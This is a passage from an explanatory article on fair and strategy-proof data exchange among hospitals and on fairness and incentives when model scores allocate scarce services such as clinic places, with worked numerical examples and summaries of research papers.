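The averages are over a lottery that decides whose data each hospital gets in each round. In this example, the best balanced arrangement lets B and C use A's data in a third of the rounds and fully shares all other data.

| Hospital | Gain received | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 from B's model + 2 from C's = 4 |
| B | 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 3 = 4.67 | 2 from A's model + 2.67 from C's = 4.67 |
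| C | 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 3 = 4.67 | 2 from A's model + 2.67 from B's = 4.67 |

The total is 13.3 points. A balanced swap between just two of the hospitals would give each 3 points, for a total of 6. The exchange is balanced only on average, so, like credits in kidney exchange, it suits institutions that trade repeatedly.

Balance eliminates a third of the possible gains here, even though giving B and C the rest of A's data would cost almost nothing. Unlike a kidney programme, which has to ration because there aren't enough kidneys, a data exchange rations on purpose to give large contributors a reason to take part.

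### Why the best exchange is hard to find

Choosing kidney exchanges is hard because two cycles that include the same patient-donor pair can't both go ahead. Data exchange avoids that problem, but the value of a dataset depends on which other datasets the hospital receives. Bhaskara and his co-authors proved that finding the balanced exchange with the largest total gain is NP-hard, and they gave an approximation algorithm that works in rounds.

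1. Give each hospital a price that reflects how far it is out of balance.
2. For each hospital separately, use the prices to give every possible supplier a weight. The aim is to find the set of suppliers whose credits, multiplied by their weights, add up to the most.
3. Since that search is also hard, sort the suppliers into buckets with similar weights and choose the best bucket.
4. Adjust the prices and repeat. The final lottery is the average of all the rounds.

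The number of buckets grows with the logarithm of the number of hospitals, and the best bucket is worth at least the whole divided by the number of buckets. If the hospitals accept a small imbalance, the algorithm therefore guarantees the largest possible total divided by a factor that grows only logarithmically.

The researchers simulated 20 participants who wanted to estimate delays on different routes through Manhattan. Their algorithm produced 1.8 times as much total gain, on average, as the best set of pairwise trades. The delays were simulated on a real map, so the result is weak evidence of how much hospitals would gain.

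### Hiding data to get a better trade

A hospital can manipulate a data exchange much as it can manipulate a kidney programme. Suppose 100 hospitals form a ring, and each one's data can improve the previous hospital's model by one point. The first and last hospitals can improve each other's models by almost ten. Trading around the ring gives each hospital one point, for a total of 100.

The last hospital can do better by hiding the data that the hospital before it needs. This breaks the ring and leaves only the trade between the first and last hospitals, which gives them almost ten points each and the other 98 nothing. A rule can remove the temptation by giving those two hospitals nearly ten points from the start, but then the total is at most about 40. In general, every strategy-proof rule that expands trades whenever it can is subject to this loss, which can grow with the square root of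 the number of hospitals.

Bhaskara and colleagues offer a strategy-proof rule that resembles top trading cycles. It finds the cycle whose smallest gain is as large as possible, scales the other gains in the cycle down to match, removes the cycle's hospitals and repeats with the rest. In the three-hospital example, it produces at most 9 points.

### Reciprocity and core stability

The balance condition is also called *reciprocity*. An exchange has *core stability* if it is in the core, meaning that no set of participants could all do strictly better by leaving to trade among themselves. Top trading cycles produces an exchange with this property.

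Suppose A always gets both other datasets, while B and C get everything in a third of the rounds and nothing in the rest. This exchange is reciprocal, with gains of 4, 2.67 and 2.67 points. But it isn't core-stable, because B and C could leave and get 3 points each by swapping with each other. The arrangement in the table is core-stable, because B and C get 4.67 points each and A can't get more than 4 in any arrangement.

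Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an exchange is reciprocal if nobody shares anything and core-stable if everyone shares everything. Akrami and colleagues proved that some exchange always meets both, provided that extra data never make a model worse and that small changes in the data have small effects. Their version of core stability is stricter than the one Bhaskara and his co-authors used, because a group that leaves doesn't have to trade reciprocally.

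The proof uses an idea from trading cycles. An arrow runs from one hospital to another whenever the first gives the second less than all its data. If the arrows form no cycle, the exchange is core-stable, because any group that might leave includes a hospital that already gets all the data the rest of the group has. In the three-hospital example, the only arrows run from A to B and from A to C. Akrami and her co-authors then used a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one such exchange is also reciprocal.

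A proof that such an exchange exists doesn't provide a fast way to find it. *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, November 2026) shows that how hard it is to find one depends on how the datasets interact. Akrami and Chaudhury developed the proofs with ChatGPT 6.0 (Astra), then checked and simplified them.

If datasets overlap, so that each is worth less to a hospital that already has the others, a fast algorithm finds an exchange that is core-stable and as close to reciprocal as the participants want. It starts from full sharing and only cuts contributions. In the example, A starts with a surplus of 8 points, and cutting what it gives to B and C restores the balance. The cuts don't reduce anyone else's credit, because when C gets less of A's data, B's data become more useful to C.

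If datasets complement each other, as tissue images and genetic markers might, cutting one hospital's contribution can make another's less valuable and upset the balance elsewhere. Finding even an approximate solution is then PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Such an equilibrium always exists, but researchers know of no fast method for finding one.

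### When sharing has a cost

Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, also accounted for what a hospital loses by sharing data, such as privacy or competitive advantage. They dropped reciprocity and required only core stability, which still ensures that no hospital is worse off for joining.

A core-stable exchange always exists if each extra batch of data benefits a hospital no more than the last, and sharing each extra batch burdens it at least as much as sharing the last. If either assumption fails, a core-stable exchange may not exist, even with three participants, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. Finding one when it exists is PPAD-hard. In the researchers' simulations, however, the number of steps their algorithm took grew in proportion to the number of participants.

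Competition makes sharing even harder, since a firm can be hurt when its data improves a rival's model. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) studies firms that might lie about how much data they have. Its contract gives every firm an equal gain, and the firm that declares the most data receives all the other firms' data.

### Free-riding on other people's data

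These models assume that hospitals already have their data. If hospitals must pay to collect it, sharing everything can discourage them from collecting more. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) shows how far data collection can fall when everyone receives the same trained model.

Suppose ten hospitals want the same model, and its accuracy depends on the number of records:

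```
accuracy = 0.95 - 2 x sqrt(10 / records)
```

Collecting each record costs a hospital the equivalent of 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital on its own would collect 1,000 records, because each additional record would cost more than it adds. Its model would be 75% accurate, which is worth 65 points after subtracting the 10-point cost of the records.

If all ten hospitals pool their records and get the same model, they still collect only 1,000 records in total, because no hospital wants to pay for another once the pool has that many. If the problem is too expensive for any one hospital to attempt alone, no hospital collects any records.

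The remedy is to make the accuracy of each hospital's model depend on what it contributes. In this example, the rule would be:

| Records a hospital gives | Model it gets back |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | One as accurate as its own records allow |
| 1,000 to about 2,600 | 75% accurate, plus slightly more than 0.01 points for each extra record |
| About 2,600 or more | The full shared model |

Each hospital now gains slightly more than it loses by contributing another record, so each contributes about 2,600. The pool has about 26,000 records, and the shared model is 91% accurate. The server can reduce accuracy by training on fewer records or adding noise, but it doesn't have to, because every hospital contributes enough to get the full model.

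The hospitals gain almost nothing. Each one's model is worth 91 points and its records cost 26, which leaves the same 65 points as working alone. Karimireddy and his co-authors point out that the entire gain goes to the people who use the model, in this case the patients. The rule is barely individually rational, so a hospital with any extra cost of joining would stay out unless the rule compensated it.

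If a hospital contributes too little data and the exchange penalizes it with a less accurate model, the hospital's patients are worse off and nobody else benefits, whereas a kidney withheld from a penalized hospital goes to another hospital's patient.

The rule also assumes that every record is equally useful and that the server knows what records cost. If costs are private, the server can still get honest reports, but it has to let hospitals with low costs contribute less.

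### One record for one record

Hakim and colleagues propose a simpler rule, in which each pair of hospitals swaps as many records as the smaller contributor has collected. If three hospitals collect 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, they end up with these totals:

| Records collected | Records received | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 + 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 + 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 3,000 |

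If the smallest hospital collects one more record, it receives two more from the others, so the rule rewards the smallest contributors most for collecting more. A hospital that collects no records receives none, so no hospital can free-ride.

Hakim and her co-authors also designed a mechanism in which hospitals report how much data they want, given their costs, and the programme tells each one how much to collect. No other assignment would make one hospital better off without making another worse off. If the programme can exclude hospitals that collect too little and ignore data submitted beyond the assigned amount, reporting honestly is a best choice for each hospital as long as the others do too. Without these powers, a hospital can understate how much it is willing to collect so that others are told to collect more, then collect more than it reported and swap for their extra records.

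### Doing just enough

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies institutions that each need a certain accuracy and want to contribute as little data as possible to reach it. (Avrim Blum also co-wrote the kidney clearing paper.) The researchers call an arrangement stable if no institution could contribute less and still reach its target, and envy-free if no institution could swap contributions with one that gives less and still reach its target. Envy here concerns how much data each institution contributes, whereas envy-freeness in prediction models concerns accuracy.

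A stable arrangement may not exist. Suppose each of three hospitals can give one sample or none. Hospital 1's sample is enough for hospitals 1 and 2 to reach their targets, hospital 2's is enough for 2 and 3, and hospital 3's is enough for 3 and 1. At least two hospitals must contribute for all three to reach their targets. But if 1 and 2 contribute, hospital 2 can stop and still reach its target with hospital 1's sample, which leaves hospital 3 short of its own. The same happens with any other pair, and if all three contribute, any one of them can stop.

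Blum and his co-authors proved that stable arrangements exist if contributions can vary continuously and small changes have limited effects on accuracy, but these arrangements can be wasteful. If one hospital's data overlap with everyone else's, it would be most efficient for that hospital to do most of the sampling, but it easily reaches its own target and has no reason to do more. With 100 hospitals, the most efficient arrangement needs on the order of ten samples, while the best stable one needs on the order of 100. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) similarly finds that some participants free-ride while others overspend, and that the total cost can be far higher than under full cooperation.

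The team also tested the standard averaging method on a dataset of handwritten characters, with four participants who each wanted 70% accuracy. A participant who secretly used only a quarter of their data still reached the target in 94% of runs. A method that asks for more data from participants who haven't yet reached their target cut that rate to 45%.

### When members leave a shared model

Some hospitals may be better off leaving even if data are free, because their patients differ from those at other hospitals. A shared model averages over those differences, much as the generic model averages over groups of patients. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, studied which groups of participants would stay together. They found that if everyone has the same, large amount of data and each group trains a single model, the only core-stable arrangement is for everyone to train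 alone. Participants with that much data gain little from data that fit them less well.

More flexible versions let each participant mix the shared model with its own or choose how much weight to give each of the others' models. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, found that participants with data of similar quality tend to join as a group.

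According to *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, a collaboration can also collapse when participants can't see how good each other's data are, until either nobody joins or only the participant with the worst data does. Kidney exchange has a milder version of this problem, since hospitals keep their easy-to-match pairs and register the rest. When payments aren't possible, the paper proposes checking data quality statistically, which makes it likely that full collaboration is an equilibrium.

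### Fake and duplicated data

A blood test will show that a donor isn't compatible, but a hospital could invent patient records or submit the same ones twice. Karimireddy and his co-authors leave fake data as an open problem. The one-for-one rule is vulnerable because a hospital could copy its own records and trade the copies for other hospitals' real records.

Dividing credit by the Shapley value also lets a hospital gain credit by copying its records. Suppose two hospitals have identical records worth 6 points to a third, so each gets 3 points. If one registers a copy under another name, each of the three identical datasets gets 2 points, and that hospital's total rises to 4 although it contributed nothing new.

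Training models centrally also prevents hospitals from passing on each other's records, because they receive only the models, but somebody still has to check the data they contribute. Hospital networks have used federated learning for several years, yet none appears to have adopted these exchange rules. The evidence for the rules so far comes from proofs, simulations and benchmark datasets.

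## When a prediction decides who gets a scarce service

Places for treatment are often scarce, unlike data and accurate predictions. If a model's scores decide who gets one of a fixed number of places, giving a place to one applicant leaves one fewer for the others.

Suppose 360 people apply for 100 places at a pain clinic. Group A has 200 applicants, of whom 100 would benefit from treatment, and group B has 160, of whom 60 would benefit. Using the generic model, the clinic gives 60 places to A and 40 to B. It then trains a personalized model and promises that neither group will get fewer places than before. A can't have more than 60 places unless B has fewer than 40, so the split has to stay the same, and the new model can help only by better identifying which applicants within each group would benefit.

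| | A's places | A's patients who benefit | B's places | B's patients who benefit | Total who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Personalized model, same split | 60 | 51 | 40 | 38 | 89 |
| Personalized model, five places moved to B | 55 | 50 | 45 | 42 | 92 |

The clinic could instead promise that no fewer people in each group will benefit, which would allow the arrangement in the last row. Group A might still object, because five fewer of its members get in and applicants can't be sure beforehand whether treatment would help them.

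Kidney exchange has more room for such promises because each pair brings a donor. Exchange creates transplants, so one hospital can gain without another losing, while a clinic with 100 places can only divide them. Hospitals also have bargaining power, because a hospital that leaves an exchange takes its donors with it. A group that stays away from the clinic leaves more places for everyone else, so it can't enforce a guarantee by staying out. Any guarantee for groups therefore has to rest on law or the clinic's own sense of fairness.

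### Applicants want the place, not an accurate score

Rationality and envy-freeness, the two conditions for personalized models, give patients a reason to be honest if they want accurate predictions. But an applicant for a scarce place wants a high score, whether or not it is accurate. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) point out that a college applicant may welcome a mistaken admission, and a defendant a mistaken low-risk rating. They prove that if someone gains as much from one kind of error as she loses from the other, an algorithm's accuracy doesn't indicate whether she is better off.

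Suppose the clinic asks applicants how many days a month they are in pain, and can't check their answers. If saying "20 days" gave them a better chance of getting the service than saying "five days", applicants with five days of pain would have a reason to say 20. The clinic can expect honest answers only if it can verify them, if applicants lose something by lying, or if the answer doesn't affect their chances. Kidney programmes have an easier task because they can check compatibility with a blood test.

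An applicant who exaggerates her pain may also harm someone else by taking their place. Even when everyone is honest, outcomes depend on who else applies. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) studied this in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, using data from New York City's high school matching system. Models that predicted who would be admitted became less accurate as the applicant pool diverged from the one in the training data. The drop was larger for schools whose rules let one new applicant change many existing decisions.

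### When a fairer cutoff makes the gap wider

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies people who change the information a model uses about them to get a better decision. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) applies it to rules designed to treat groups equally. In the paper's setup, people can raise their scores by a limited amount and do so only if it gets them accepted. They can't lie about their group, and the rule doesn't use group membership in its decisions.

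Suppose two groups of equal size have the scores below, and the most accurate rule accepts everyone with at least 60.

| Score of at least | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 60 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 50 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 40 | 70% | 50% | 20 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 narrows the gap from 20 points to 10. But if everyone can add up to 20 points by exaggerating, a cutoff of 60 admits people with true scores of 40 or more, and a cutoff of 70 admits those with 50 or more. The gap is then 20 points with the cutoff of 60 and 30 with the cutoff of 70, which was supposed to be fairer. The higher cutoff had narrowed the gap by excluding people in the better-off group who scored just below it, and those people can now get in by exaggerating.

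Estornell and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the data, such a reversal happens for some range of exaggeration if and only if the fairer rule has the higher cutoff. If people could add only ten points in this example, the stricter rule would still have the smaller gap, so there would be no reversal. The researchers also found that reversals were common in experiments on several standard datasets. The published version, *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), adds that no reversal occurs when a rule becomes fairer by accepting more people.

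The theorem doesn't apply directly to the clinic. When one scoring method and one cutoff apply to everyone, the number of places determines the cutoff, so a fairer rule can't be a stricter one. If all applicants could exaggerate equally, their ranking wouldn't change and their effort would be wasted. The danger for a service with a fixed number of places is that some people can exaggerate more easily than others. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) treats the difficulty of meeting a rule's criteria as a question of fairness in its own right, because that difficulty varies from person to person.

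Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to manipulate. But according to *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), hiding a fairness rule leads to the rejection of qualified people, while publishing it invites reversals.

### Envy-freeness and equal error rates

Applicants might lie about which group they belong to, and Patty and Penn worked out when nobody would want to. In their model, people choose how to behave, and an algorithm makes a decision about each person based on a noisy signal of that choice and the person's group. They call the algorithm envy-free if nobody, given their own circumstances, would prefer to be in the other group. This is close to strategy-proofness, as they note, but it covers only lies about group membership.

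They proved that, if there are only two possible decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, an algorithm is envy-free exactly when it has equal error rates. The same logic applies to the clinic, where the generic model gives places to half of the applicants in each group who would benefit (50 of 100 in A and 30 of 60 in B) and to a tenth of the others. An applicant would therefore have the same chance of a place in either group.

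With the personalized model, the clinic keeps its promise, but the two groups' chances are no longer equal. When the places are split 60 and 40, an applicant who would benefit has a 51% chance of getting a place in group A and a 63% chance in group B. A's applicants therefore have reason to envy B's, even though slightly more of A's applicants benefit than before. Even a perfect model couldn't raise A's chance above 60%, because A has only 60 places for 100 people who would benefit. The clinic could equalize the chances only by taking places from B, which would break its promise, or by choosing less accurately among B's applicants.

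The equivalence can fail when there are three or more possible decisions. Suppose everyone values a phone appointment half as much as a visit. If applicants in one group always get a phone appointment, and those in the other get a visit half the time and nothing otherwise, the error rates differ but neither group envies the other.

Equal error rates also conflict with another common standard, predictive parity, which requires a decision to be equally informative about people in either group. Under the generic model, 83% of A's places go to people who benefit, compared with 75% of B's, because a larger share of A's applicants would benefit. Except in special cases, no algorithm can meet both standards. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was about these two standards. ProPublica found that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and the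 company that sells it answered that a high score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants.

### Envy between individuals

*Envy-Free Classification*, by Maria-Florina Balcan, Travis Dick, Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia, applies the idea to individuals. Procaccia also helped design the Mix and Match rule for hospitals. A model gives each person a lottery over outcomes, such as different credit card offers, and must ensure that nobody prefers another person's lottery to their own. Within that limit, whoever runs the model can design it to serve their own interests.

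Envy-freeness is workable for advertising because many people can see the same advertisement. Giving everyone their favourite outcome is always envy-free, and the designer looks for a cheaper envy-free option. But if everybody wants the same one good outcome, envy-freeness requires giving them all the same chance of getting it. The four researchers call this an unreasonable constraint. In the clinic, it would mean a lottery giving each applicant a 28% chance. Only about 44 of the 100 people chosen would benefit, compared with 80 under the generic model.

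Even where envy-freeness makes sense, a model that is envy-free on its training data may not be envy-free for new people. The researchers proved that, without restrictions on the model, the number of people needed in the training data for envy-freeness to carry over can grow exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, their theorem allows cases where even 524,288 people aren't enough. Far fewer are needed if the model is a random mixture of a few simple ones.

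In *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019), Kim, Korolova and colleagues wanted to let a decision-maker consider merit without ignoring what people want. They began with individual fairness, a principle that Cynthia Dwork and others formalized in 2012. It requires people who are similar for the purpose at hand to have similar chances of each outcome, so it needs an agreed measure of how similar any two people are.

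Suppose a university is assigning interviews to three equally qualified students, and each has a different favourite among three employers. Individual fairness requires all three to have the same lottery, so they can't each be sure of their favourite. If each student values only her favourite, the best common lottery satisfies one of the three on average. Envy-freeness allows all three to have their favourites, but then a fourth student with much lower grades might envy one of them for her interview.

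Preference-informed fairness permits both giving the first three students their favourite interviews and refusing the fourth. It requires that, for every other person, there is some lottery that you like no better than your own and that would have been individually fair compared with that person's. The first student's outcome meets this condition because she prefers a guaranteed interview with her favourite employer to either of the other two interviews. The fourth student's does because her grades are so different from the others' that the measure of similarity allows her a very different outcome.

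The condition doesn't guarantee that anyone is happy. Suppose everybody wants outcome p, but the decision-maker gives half of them q and the other half r, neither of which anyone wants. No one envies anyone, so the arrangement meets the condition. Kim and colleagues suggest also requiring that each person do at least as well as under some chosen individually fair arrangement. This requirement is much like individual rationality in kidney exchange, except that it compares the outcome with a benchmark lottery instead of with staying out.

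When everyone wants the same single service, though, preferences make no difference and the condition reduces to individual fairness. If two applicants' needs differ by 0.1 on the agreed scale, their chances of getting the service can differ by at most ten percentage points. A strict cutoff violates this, because the last applicant admitted and the first one refused may be almost identical. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves that fixed cutoffs also violate individual fairness when people adapt their behaviour. To meet the condition, a clinic would need a weighted lottery, at least near the cutoff, and some places would then go to people with lower scores.

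### Envy between groups, and what it costs to remove

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah relax the individual condition in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*. A model is group envy-free if the members of each group, on average, like their own outcomes at least as much as those of any other group. When everyone values a place equally, the same share of each group gets a place.

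Under the generic model, 30% of A's applicants and 25% of B's get a place, so B envies A. Removing the envy means giving about 56 places to A and 44 to B, which breaks the promise that A will keep its 60. If the clinic compares A and B separately among people who would benefit and among those who wouldn't, neither group envies the other under the generic model. So whether the clinic has to move any places depends on whom it compares.

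Hossain and colleagues also criticize the version of envy-freeness that compares groups by running one group's data through another group's model. Suppose everyone wants to be accepted, and a lender accepts all of group B and rejects all of group A. If B's model can recognize members of A from their other details and reject them, A gains nothing by using B's model, so the policy passes the test. Ustun and colleagues' rationality condition limits how far a lender can do this.

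Removing group envy can be expensive for whoever runs the model. Hossain and colleagues construct a worst case with two groups of 50 people and two advertisements. Each group wants a different advertisement. Showing a group the one it wants costs the company one unit per person, and showing it the other costs nothing. A company that ignores fairness shows everybody the advertisement they don't want, at no cost, and each group envies the other. To remove the envy, each group must be at least as likely to see the advertisement it wants as the other group is to see that same advertisement. The two groups' chances of seeing what they want must then add up to at least 100%, so the company pays at least 50 units. This loss falls on the company while the viewers gain, so it is less of an objection than a loss to patients would be.

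In simulations with five advertisements and 40 randomly generated cases per setting, the method cut group envy by about half or more compared with a model that ignored fairness. Its losses were higher than that model's but lower than those of a model that put heavy weight on giving people what they wanted.

### What machine learning and mechanism design each miss

A clinic that ranks applicants by a score needs a good prediction and a good rule for dividing places, but different research communities usually study these two problems. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* that neither community can judge such a system alone.

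Machine learning, in their account, tends to treat people as data points who don't react to the model. Its fairness tests usually assume that a positive decision is worth the same to everyone, and often ignore limits on the number of positive decisions. Mechanism design, the study of rules such as those for kidney exchange, accounts for strategic behavior and scarcity, but it usually assumes that people know their preferences and that the designer's information is sound. It therefore does little to address scores that are less reliable for some groups because of how those groups were treated in the past.

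The main example is online advertising. A model may predict who would click on a job advertisement equally well for men and women, and an auction may allocate space correctly given those predictions. Women can still see the advertisement less often, because advertisers of other products bid more for their attention. The unfairness arises from combining the model and the auction, even though each meets its own standard.

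The paper also cautions against treating every response to a model as cheating. A student who learns that a college looks at grades may study harder or may choose easier courses, and the grade alone won't show which. This is a position paper, so it offers no combined method. For the clinic, it implies checking both how accurate the scores are for each group and how the places are divided among the groups, since equal accuracy doesn't ensure a fair split.

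### Whether better predictions are worth paying for

A more accurate prediction helps only if it changes who gets a place, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out for healthcare. If a clinic has 50 places and its model gets better at ranking the 50 neediest applicants among themselves, the same people get in as before.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, ask whether individual predictions are necessary. They compare two ways of spending a fixed budget. The first is to pay for a model and help the individuals with the lowest predicted welfare. The second is to send help to the worst-off units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and let local staff leave out the people who need it least.

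In one of the researchers' illustrations, 1,000 pupils attend equal-sized schools. The unit method can reach half the schools and skip the best-off 30% of pupils in each, so it helps 350 pupils. The individual method helps 280, because its model costs 20% of the budget. If all 280 get the full benefit, the unit method does better as long as more than 80% of its 350 pupils also get it. That is likely when poor pupils are concentrated in a few schools. Using household income as a stand-in for welfare, the researchers found that the unit method did better in eight school districts around Los Angeles, while individual prediction did better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

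They proved more generally that prediction does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. The result depends on the price of prediction and on competent local staff. The case for using prediction is much stronger if a clinic already has a good model, since it doesn't have to pay for it again. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the comparison to cases where privacy rules limit the data.

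*Beyond Accuracy* seems to disagree, arguing that AI often helps most where resources are scarcest. Both claims can be true because each choice matters more when there are fewer places, but a small budget also leaves less to spend on patients after paying for the model.

Money spent on prediction could instead pay for more places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that prediction is only one of several ways to improve welfare, along with expanding access and making the service more effective. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare prediction with expanding access in programmes that aim to reach the people at greatest risk, using long-term unemployment in Germany as their case.

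With the same 100 places, the clinic helps nine more people using the personalized model than using the generic one. If six in ten extra places went to people who would benefit, the clinic would need 15 more places to do as well with the generic model. Adding places would also give the clinic more freedom, because it could divide those 15 between the groups as it chose without breaking its promise, with 60 places still going to A and 40 to B.

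Waiting for more information can also improve a prediction, but it can mean losing the chance to help some people. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) simulated 10,000 people over six periods and found that when risk is very unequal, helping people later sometimes does no more good than helping them at once, even with better predictions. A large budget also favours acting early. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) gives the example of a hospital with too few closely monitored beds, where doctors can wait for more test results before choosing patients. The patients at highest risk leave the pool first, so by the time the doctors know more, some of those they most needed to find are beyond help.
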